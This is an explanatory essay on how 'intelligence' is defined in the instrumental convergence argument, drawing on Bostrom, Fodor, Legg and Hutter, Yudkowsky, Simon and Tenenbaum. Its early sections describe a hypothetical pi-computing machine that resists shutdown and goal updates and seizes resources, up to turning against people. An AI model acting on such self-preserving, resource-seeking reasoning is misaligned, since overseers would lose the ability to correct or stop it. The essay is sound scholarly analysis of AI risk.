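# Is Intelligence Means-End Problem-Solving? Definitions of Intelligence in the Instrumental Convergence Argument

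## The instrumental convergence argument and its definition of intelligence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that highly intelligent agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. The idea comes from the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports the conclusion that a capable enough AI system could come into conflict with people even if its designers gave it an aim that sounds harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a recent restatement, argues that almost any goal could end in catastrophe this way, because nearly any goal involves subgoals, and people may threaten an AI's self-preservation or its hold on resources.

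Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, wrote two early papers on the subject in 2008. He derived a set of "basic AI drives" from the requirement that a rational system's choices be coherent. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, kept the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) observed that filing a tax return helps people with all sorts of aims, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

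The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the formulation of the argument in Bostrom's paper as a leading one. Bostrom is also unusually explicit in that paper about what "intelligent" means, and much of the later disagreement depends on how that word is defined.

### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The machine has a reason to secure electricity, spare processors and its own continued running, but only because these would let it calculate more digits.

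A person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, according to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). Almost everyone agrees that this is an important part of being rational in action, and some philosophers have argued that it is the only part.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's first of two claims, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the final goal of curing disease, or of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

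The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is logically possible rather than what is easy to build. Bostrom expects it to be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than anything resembling human values.

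The orthogonality thesis alone makes the behaviour of advanced machines seem impossible to predict, since a machine might have any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis makes it somewhat more predictable. Achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and circumstances, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper discusses five such goals.

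Self-preservation is the most obvious instrumental goal. An agent whose goal concerns the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The pi machine may place no value on its own existence and still have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't compute pi while it is off.

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's present final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to serve those goals later if it still has them, so the pi machine has reason to resist an update that would make it care about prime numbers instead. (Any competent planner still revises its subgoals as information comes in.) For software that can copy itself or change bodies, Bostrom thinks this goal is in a sense more basic than survival. The pi machine's final goal requires only that something go on computing pi. In some cases, though, an agent may have reason to change its final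 goals. It might adopt a new one so that trading partners can trust it to keep a bargain, or because others have preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal concerning its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might even delete a part of its goals that takes more resources to store than that part is ever likely to be worth.

Bostrom includes cognitive enhancement in the list because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are about. How much reason an agent has to pursue it depends heavily on circumstances, since thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva looks for a rock to settle on and digests part of its brain once it has attached itself.

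Better technology helps an agent turn what it has more efficiently into what it values. For the pi machine, that could be a faster algorithm. But what counts as better depends on the agent's goals, and the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons for doing so.

The last instrumental goal is acquiring resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal need not limit how much of them it seeks. Suppose the goal is to make 32 paperclips and the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own ranking of outcomes. Once it has made the paperclips, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is less valuable than the one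 before, but the agent keeps checking as long as it can use the extra resources without giving up anything that matters to it and no other action ranks higher.

Together, the two theses suggest that the pi machine could be dangerous. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself, and people are both a possible threat and a physical resource. It might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yielded the most digits, but it would stop if it came to expect more digits from a world without them.

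Bostrom qualifies this argument. An agent that cannot easily gather resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and rivals of similar power would complicate matters in ways that Bostrom admits nobody yet understands well. Bostrom claims to predict only what a superintelligence would pursue, not the particular actions it would take, since it might find methods that would never occur to a human.

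### The step that depends on intelligence

Thorstad splits Bostrom's formulation into two claims that need separate support, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Realization is about how the world works, and would hold even if no agent ever noticed it. The word "intelligent" appears only in Goal Pursuit. Thorstad thinks this second claim is much harder to establish, and some researchers have tried to support it with formal "power-seeking theorems".

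Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The paper shows what this definition leaves out with a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man would still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he were superb at arranging his life around the preference. An agent could also be highly intelligent in this sense while lacking whatever faculty a full grasp of moral facts might require.

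Bostrom uses such a thin definition because his aim in the paper is to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and he considers instrumental rationality the most relevant concept for that. Whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable may matter for other purposes, but a system whose behaviour is neither could still be very powerful.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. If its designers are competent enough to give it the goal they intended, one can expect it to have that goal. If someone made it by copying a human brain, one can expect it to inherit some human motives. Otherwise, one can ask what it would have instrumental reason to do under almost any goal. Bostrom argues that this third method becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise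 its instrumental reasons and so to act on them.

Suppose that extra processors would let the pi machine compute more digits. A machine with little skill at prediction may never discover this and will keep using the hardware it has. A more skilled machine works out the connection, recognizes that it has a reason to get more processors, and tries to get them. Other things being equal, then, the more intelligent the machine, the more likely it is to seek processors. Bostrom therefore concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means far better than any human.

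If intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, the claim about recognition is close to true by definition, since noticing that processors would help uses that skill. The inference fails if intelligence is some other quality, such as memory for faces or an ear for verse, because having more of it would not imply that a machine sees a use for processors. Bostrom relies on the same definition for the orthogonality thesis, reasoning that an agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal. Anyone who rejects the definition therefore has to reexamine both halves of the argument.

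The move from recognising a reason to acting on it is less secure, because an agent can have a skill without using it. The person described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy *adopts* suitable means, whereas an agent with great skill at means-ends reasoning is, strictly, only good at finding them. Bostrom mostly treats finding and adopting means as the same thing, though he grants in a parenthesis that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. The gap looks small for a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it is wider for an agent with several conflicting goals.

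### Three senses of the word in *Superintelligence*

Two years after the paper, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the two theses part of a much longer argument that machines will surpass people, may then improve themselves very quickly, could gain an advantage that nobody can reverse, and might use it for ends that people do not share. In his five-post series *Critique of Superintelligence* (2018), James Fodor objects that the word "intelligence" changes meaning over the course of this argument. The first post, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, distinguishes three conceptions of intelligence and gives page numbers for each.

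On page 22, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Intelligence here means performance across the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Fodor takes intelligence in this sense to be a bundle of many abilities, some of which support each other while others are unrelated or even interfere with each other. In Fodor's reading, Bostrom relies on this definition when he credits a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers" that include hacking, social manipulation, strategy and technological research.

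Around pages 70 to 76, Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity, something like IQ, that a system can have more or less of. He needs such a quantity to argue for explosive self-improvement. If a system improves itself at a rate proportional to its level of intelligence *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI* for some positive constant *k*, and *I* grows exponentially. Fodor objects that a bundle of separate abilities supplies no single *I* to put into the equation. A commenter under the post replied that an AI could improve along several variables at once. This is mathematically possible, since several quantities can grow exponentially if each increases the growth of the others. Whether the abilities in question reinforce one another enough for this to happen remains open. The more recent *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also criticizes the single-quantity view, building on the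 work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below human ability in others.

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis on page 107, where he again uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, as in the 2012 paper. Fodor ends the post by rating how plausible four of the book's key developments would be under each conception of intelligence.

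| Development | Performance across human tasks | A single scale | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the cognitive superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change to goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the book's argument. Müller and Cannon (2021) make a similar objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, using two senses of "intelligence" instead of three. Fodor concedes that the ratings are vague and subjective, and a defender of Bostrom would probably dispute the superpowers row first. An agent that is good at means-ends reasoning in general should be good at noticing which skills it lacks and finding ways to acquire them, and cognitive enhancement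 is one of the five convergent goals. Fodor accepts that such reasoning would help but thinks the superpowers clearly require much more, though Fodor does not try to show how much more in the post.

### Rival conceptions of intelligence

Some accounts do not define intelligence as means-end problem-solving. Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence of the kind humans have includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. *After Orthogonality*, an essay on ethics and AI in The Gradient, describes rational action as taking part well in practices such as mathematics or friendship, with no strict division between means and ends. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence by the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities, as measured by tests psychologists use on people. Other researchers define intelligence as the capacity to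 learn, or as understanding, without reference to goals.

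## Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

The view that these accounts reject is much older than AI. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that a doctor takes healing as the end, without deliberating about whether to heal, and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do straight away. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a set of course notes, quotes this passage to introduce a 1959 computer program that worked in much the same way.

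AI researchers have mostly agreed with Aristotle. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions of intelligence, including John McCarthy's: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Marvin Minsky defines it as the ability to solve hard problems. Definitions like these apply equally to a person, a rat or a machine, and require no assumptions about how any of them thinks. Legg and Hutter argue for including goals in the definition because, although an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

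### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the General Problem Solver (GPS), a computer program, at a conference in Paris in 1959. According to Nilsson (2010), a history of AI, they thought of GPS as a theory of how people solve problems as well as a way of getting a computer to solve them. Other programs of the time also broke problems into subproblems, but GPS chose its subproblems in a new way, which Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis.

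The program compares the present situation with the goal and finds a difference. It looks for an "operator", an action that reduces that kind of difference. If it can apply the operator, it does so and compares again. If the operator has a precondition that does not yet hold, the program makes that precondition a subgoal and starts a new copy of itself to work on it. That copy may have to start another. The program stops when no difference remains.

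Newell and Simon's example in *Human Problem Solving* (1972) is a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start, so getting it to work becomes a subgoal. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one. That difference is one of communication, and a telephone removes it. The parent then meets the subgoals in reverse order, phoning the shop, which fits the battery, so that the car starts and the child gets to school.

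Two features of this procedure matter for instrumental convergence. First, the goal is an input, so the same loop that gets a child to school would work on a logic puzzle if someone supplied the right operators. Second, the program generates goals that nobody gave it. It pursues a battery because driving requires a working car, which is what Bostrom means by an instrumental goal. A precondition shared by many operators, such as having money, will repeatedly become a subgoal. Still, GPS pursues only what its chosen operators require, and it stops once the child is at school.

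The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggested. For each new kind of problem, someone had to write a table listing the possible differences and the operators that would reduce them, so people supplied a lot of the intelligence themselves. Nilsson reports that GPS did not last long either as a program or as a theory of human thinking, although later systems built on it. Psychologists kept using the idea behind it for longer. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) still described the general structure of human cognition as means-ends problem solving, but added a notion of "strength" to explain why people's performance varies and why it improves with practice.

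A simplified version of the program also has trouble with more than one goal. In *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the parent wants to get the child to school and still have money at the end. The parent has money at the start, so the program marks that goal as achieved. It then gives all the money to the repair shop to get the child to school, and never rechecks the first goal. According to the notes, the original GPS may not have had this fault. Rechecking would reveal the conflict, but to decide how much money arriving on time is worth, an agent also needs some way of ranking outcomes.

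### The rational agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* organises the field around agents that rank outcomes. Its chapter *Classical Planning* (2010) repeats the book's definition of AI as "the study of rational action" and treats planning as critical for that reason. The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. A rational agent chooses the available action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knew.

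Suppose getting the child to school on time is worth 10 points, and the drawbacks of each option subtract 3 points for a taxi and 1 point for the mechanic. A taxi has a 95% chance of arriving on time, so its expected score is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5. The mechanic has a 60% chance of fixing the car in time, for an expected score of 6 − 1 = 5. A rational agent takes the taxi, and that choice is still rational if the taxi then breaks down.

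Legg and Hutter give another example of a good choice that leads to a bad outcome. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He hands over the note if the player says "yes" and keeps it if the player says "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering "yes" each time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and live, but nobody would call "no" the more intelligent answer.

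Unlike means-ends analysis, which is a method for making choices, Russell and Norvig's model is a standard for judging them. A system could meet the standard by searching, following rules or looking up answers in an enormous table. The standard also includes no test of whether the performance measure is good. The man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays could be perfectly rational by this standard, as long as the measure reflected his own preferences. The model therefore fits well with Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

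It is less useful for comparing agents. A person who does a thousand jobs imperfectly is far more intelligent than a thermostat that does its one job perfectly, so a definition has to account for breadth.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter set out to measure breadth and skill together. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they described intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The 2007 paper turns this phrase into an equation:

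Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. It takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number that indicates how well things are going.
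- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- E is the set of all environments that meet this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Games of chance qualify, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the toss.
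- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The limit on total reward lets Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how far ahead an agent should plan. The usual way to add up rewards over an endless future is to shrink later ones by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever horizon one picks, some tasks will need a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead let each environment spread its limited reward over time in its own way.

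The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. In a toy world with only two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5, the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.4 in the simple environment and the maximum, 1.0, in the complex one. Agent B expects 0.6 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one.

| | Simple environment (weight 1/4) | Complex environment (weight 1/32) | Universal intelligence |
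|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.100 + 0.031 = 0.131 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.150 + 0 = 0.150 |

Agent B scores as more intelligent, even though it fails completely at the harder-looking task. The simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one, so B's lead of 0.2 in the simple environment outweighs A's lead of 1.0 in the complex one.

This is deliberate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learning program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations. They are unsure where people would rank, because the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses and some learning algorithms might do better across all computable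 environments. Even a very complex environment can be easy, since it may give full reward whatever the agent does.

AIXI has the highest score on this scale. It is a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, and no computer could run it. It considers every environment in E that fits its experience so far, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI shows that the highest score comes from maximising expected reward. Every increase in expected reward raises Υ, so an agent that stopped trying at "good enough" would score lower than an otherwise identical agent that carried on.

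### Objections to the measure

The choice of reference machine is the most awkward problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K depends on the language. Switching reference machines changes K by no more than a fixed amount, because one machine can always simulate the other. But even a small change in K can reverse the ranking of two agents. If the two toy environments swapped complexities on another machine, a shift of only three bits each, Agent A would score 0.263 and Agent B would score 0.019.

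Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change in this way. They suggest using only very simple reference machines, and expect the choice among those to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. The 2007 reply therefore needs an independent argument that certain machines are more natural than others. Without one, a claim that one advanced system is slightly more intelligent than another would mean little, though this may not matter much for comparing Deep Blue with a person.

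Researchers also disagree about why simple environments should count for more. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward it. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A polynomial can produce the same four numbers followed by 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

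Anyone who drops Occam's razor needs another way to weight the environments. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Even in finite cases, the "no free lunch" theorems show that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better than any other on average. Legg and Hutter defend their measure by noting that these theorems don't apply to it, because it weights environments unequally. A general measure of intelligence therefore has to assume something about which environments matter, though not necessarily that simpler ones matter more.

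Critics also complain that nobody can calculate Υ, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, which no finite set of tests can establish. If they had defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The reply seems fair if approximations are possible. Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and used it to evaluate several artificial agents.

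The reward signal raises a deeper issue for instrumental convergence. Legg and Hutter include one because an agent must have a way to learn its task. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude anything that lacks language, including dogs and cats. So they reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. Every agent then has the same goal in the narrow sense of getting reward, although in a broader sense the goal varies with what each environment rewards.

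Legg and Hutter concede that this arrangement is artificial, since the universe does not issue rewards. In people, pleasure and pain come from inside, but an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They say a more accurate model would have a separate "goal system" that rewards the agent according to the state of the world, but they find it enough for their purposes to treat this system as part of the environment.

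That may suit a learning program, but it is a poor fit for Bostrom's pi machine. If the machine were offered a reward for solving a maze, it might ignore the maze and keep calculating. It would then score badly on Υ even if it were very good at getting digits. Bostrom's definition concerns skill at serving the ends an agent already has, while Legg and Hutter measure skill at serving ends set by the environment. Treating digits as the pi machine's reward would fix the mismatch, but different agents would then take different tests, and the measure was meant to compare them on a single scale.

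### Optimisation power, prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed a measure that starts from the agent's own preferences instead of a reward signal. In the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he suggested ranking all the possible outcomes from best to worst by those preferences, then asking what fraction of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent actually achieved. The smaller the fraction, the more the agent has narrowed down the future. Taking the logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

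optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that gets the best of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An agent that only reaches the best quarter has exerted 2 bits. Bits add up across independent problems, so an agent that gets the best of 1,024 outcomes on two such problems exerts 20 bits. The measure depends only on how the outcomes rank, so the best one counts for 10 bits whether it is vastly or barely better than the second best.

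Luck can also produce a high score. Choosing at random among 1,024 outcomes will hit the best one about once in 1,024 tries, so a single success is weaker evidence of skill than a run of them. Choosing the preference ordering is a bigger difficulty. After a rock has rolled down a hill, one can always invent an ordering that ranks its exact resting place first, and credit the rock with many bits of optimisation. To avoid this, one has to fix the ordering before seeing the result, perhaps by studying the system's earlier behaviour. One must also decide how to divide up and weight the possible outcomes, which resembles the reference-machine problem.

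Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, so that a system which gets the same result with less computation counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter reject this idea. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would think it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a goal for AI engineers rather than part of intelligence. François Chollet, by contrast, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. For forecasting what a machine could do to the world, total optimisation power seems more relevant than efficiency, since a wasteful system can still achieve its goals if it has enough hardware.

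In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe intelligence less mathematically, as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver going to the airport predicts that a light is about to change or that the car in front will brake, and steers by finding a series of turns that ends at the airport.

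Prediction and steering relate to goals differently. As two drivers get better at prediction, they should agree more about the traffic, because their predictions are tested against the same traffic. Getting better at steering gives them no reason to agree on a destination, so one may be going to the airport and the other to the beach. The account is therefore a version of the means-end conception that doesn't specify which ends an intelligent agent will pursue.

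Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, arrives at a similar pair after considering six definitions, including reward optimisation. Chen borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for making everyday concepts precise, which asks whether a definition is satisfactory rather than whether it is true. Carnap's four criteria were similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Chen finds predictive ability the most promising of the six definitions, but objects that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, and considers this more satisfactory than a definition based on reward.

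Legg and Hutter's equation does fairly well on exactness. Chen warns against definitions that rely on vague words such as "broad" and "complex", and the equation replaces "a wide range of environments" with a mathematically specified set. It does worse on testability, which Chen counts as a sign of fruitfulness, because a test can only approximate the score. Someone who accepts Chen's criticisms can still think of intelligence as means-end skill, because Chen's replacement definition also relies on goals, or something very like them. A prediction benefits an agent only by some standard of benefit, and a reward signal is one way to supply that standard.

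### Good enough or as good as possible

Skill at finding means does not determine when a system should stop looking for better ones. GPS stops as soon as no difference remains between the situation and the goal, without checking whether another route to the school would have been more reliable. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Both use means-end reasoning, but they would behave very differently with spare resources.

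Suppose an agent wants to deliver a package and is content with any plan that has at least a 95% chance of success. It finds one and stops looking. A maximiser with the same goal keeps looking for a better plan. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, improving the chance from 99% to 99.9% raises expected utility by only 0.009, but the maximiser will do it whenever the extra effort lowers its expected utility by less than that. If it cares only about the package, the effort may not lower its expected utility. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps recounting its 32 paperclips for the same reason.

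Simon, one of the three creators of GPS, popularised the word "satisficing" for stopping at an option that is good enough. In a 1955 paper, he described someone selling a house who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it, without first working out the best price the market could yield. Simon expected people to raise their standard when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are scarce. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon compared the maximiser to someone who searches a haystack for the sharpest needle when one sharp enough to sew with would do.

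Simon argued for satisficing mainly because people lack the time, information and computing power to maximise. But a maximiser could take the effort of searching into account and stop when further search was no longer worth it, which would often look just like satisficing. And if satisficing is only a way of coping with limited minds, a machine with far fewer limits would have less need of it.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum offers a defence that does not depend on limits. *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about his book on what he calls the extended theory of rationality, starts from actions that take time. Someone baking a cake turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. In this theory, an end is something the person is already doing. Rationality requires her to take *sufficient* means to it and to do nothing between steps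 that would make the cake impossible. But her end is indeterminate, since she has never settled exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready.

Now suppose she enjoys the radio. One more millisecond of listening will never ruin the cake, so at every moment she may prefer to listen a little longer. If she always acts on that preference, she will never bake the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must sometimes *permit* her not to choose the option she most prefers, and must *require* her to use some of these permissions before it is too late. There are many acceptable moments to stop and no best one, so for ends like hers "maximizing is literally impossible". Checking each moment separately is also not enough to judge her, because the whole afternoon might be irrational even if every moment of listening was rational.

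Decision theorists will answer that there must be a last acceptable moment, even if nobody can identify it. Tenenbaum responds with a puzzle from Warren Quinn. A scientist attaches an electric shock device to someone and pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart and can never turn the device down. Each step seems worth taking, but at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly give back all the money. According to decision theory, there must be some last setting at which it is rational to stop. Tenenbaum then imagines someone whose back already hurts as much as the shocks would at that setting, and who can earn $100,000 by accepting one undetectable increase in pain. Tenenbaum argues that decision theory would require her to refuse the money, though refusing hardly seems rationally required.

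A decision theorist could blame the person's preferences. She prefers each setting to the one before it and the first to the last, so her preferences go in a circle, and standard decision theory is not meant to guide people with circular preferences. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it has to give up the claim that the theory covers every agent with ends. People with ordinary, vague aims may often have circular preferences.

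Whether a machine has reason to maximise depends on its goal. An agent whose goal is to "calculate as many digits of pi as possible" does, because no number of digits is enough. But an agent whose goal is to "make a good cake" could be superb at prediction and planning without trying to make every cake as good as possible. Some researchers argue that capable agents must end up maximising expected utility anyway, but this does not follow from the definition of intelligence. Satisficing does not guarantee restraint, either. An agent content with a 95% chance of delivering its package could settle on a drastic plan if that was the first adequate one it found.

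Tenenbaum's theory is weakest on choices under risk, such as the package example. *Rational Powers in Action III* admits that the theory seems at first to have no place for these choices and that decision theory is best suited to them. Brunero raises a related objection in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. Tenenbaum claims that people are instrumentally irrational if they knowingly fail to pursue some sufficient means to an end they are pursuing. Brunero imagines Patty, the head of a philosophy department, who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead she lobbies committee members and writes a detailed proposal, unsure whether either will succeed. Patty seems perfectly rational, even though she is passing up the only means she knows to be sufficient.

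Tenenbaum suggests that in such cases the person's end is really *trying* to get the result, and lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero thinks this gets Patty's reasoning wrong, since she wants a logician, not just an attempt to get one. The suggestion also excuses too much. In a second version of the story, the mathematics department has offered Patty one of its own posts, and she only has to collect the paperwork from its building. She has an intense phobia of the building, so she refuses and goes on lobbying the committee. This time she does seem irrational. But she is just as unwilling to take the sure route as she was when it involved blackmail, so if unwillingness excuses her in one case, it should excuse her in the other. According to Brunero, the difference is that Patty has a good reason for refusing to blackmail the dean and no good reason for avoiding the building. Telling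 the cases apart requires judging her reasons, and Tenenbaum's principles about means and ends provide no way to do that.

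## Intelligence that includes judging one's own goals

Seeing why Patty is reasonable to refuse blackmail and unreasonable to avoid a building requires judging her reasons as well as her means. Some philosophers think that any agent with general intelligence could make such judgments, and could also judge its own final goals. If they are right, a highly intelligent machine whose goal is to compute pi might ask whether more digits are worth having and decide that they are not.

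### Hume, Kant and future Tuesdays

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason can correct a desire in only two ways, by showing that it rests on a false belief or that the means won't work. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass stops wanting to when she learns that it contains petrol. A desire that involves neither mistake is not contrary to reason, and Hume wrote that this holds even for preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so knowing that a medicine works will lead someone to take it only if she wants to get better. *Gift Game Metatheory* traces game theory's purely instrumental notion of rationality to Hume, and accepts it as a way to keep models simple but not as an account of how people act.

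Immanuel Kant disagreed on both points. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that reason can test the principle behind an action by asking whether one could will that everyone act on it. A man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't, fails the test because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. Kant thought that recognising this gives the man a motive not to make the promise, whatever else he wants.

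Müller and Cannon summarise Kant as holding that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. This conflates rationality with intelligence, which Kant kept apart. Early in the *Groundwork* he lists understanding, wit and judgement among the gifts that can do great harm when the will that uses them isn't good, and he remarks that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous. We recognise that a false promise is wrong by using practical reason, which Kant thought ordinary people have without being especially clever. A Kantian could therefore accept that a very clever machine might have terrible goals, but deny that it would be fully rational.

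Philosophers today hold versions of both positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a button will start one. He ought to press it on a "Desire-Based Theory", but on a "Value-Based Theory" what he ought to do depends on what is worth achieving, so presumably he ought not to. The Desire-Based Theory still allows some criticism of people's aims, since a smoker who wants health above all has reason to give up the aim of lighting a cigarette. But it doesn't allow criticism of a person's strongest desires, only of their belief about which desires are strongest.

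Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is a problem for Hume because he has made no factual mistake. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt as much as pain on any other day and that he will be the one to feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would, though on Monday he didn't care about it. Parfit thought the preference itself was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. A follower of Hume can answer that the man is merely very odd, and that he seems irrational because any real person who talked like this would probably be confused about something.

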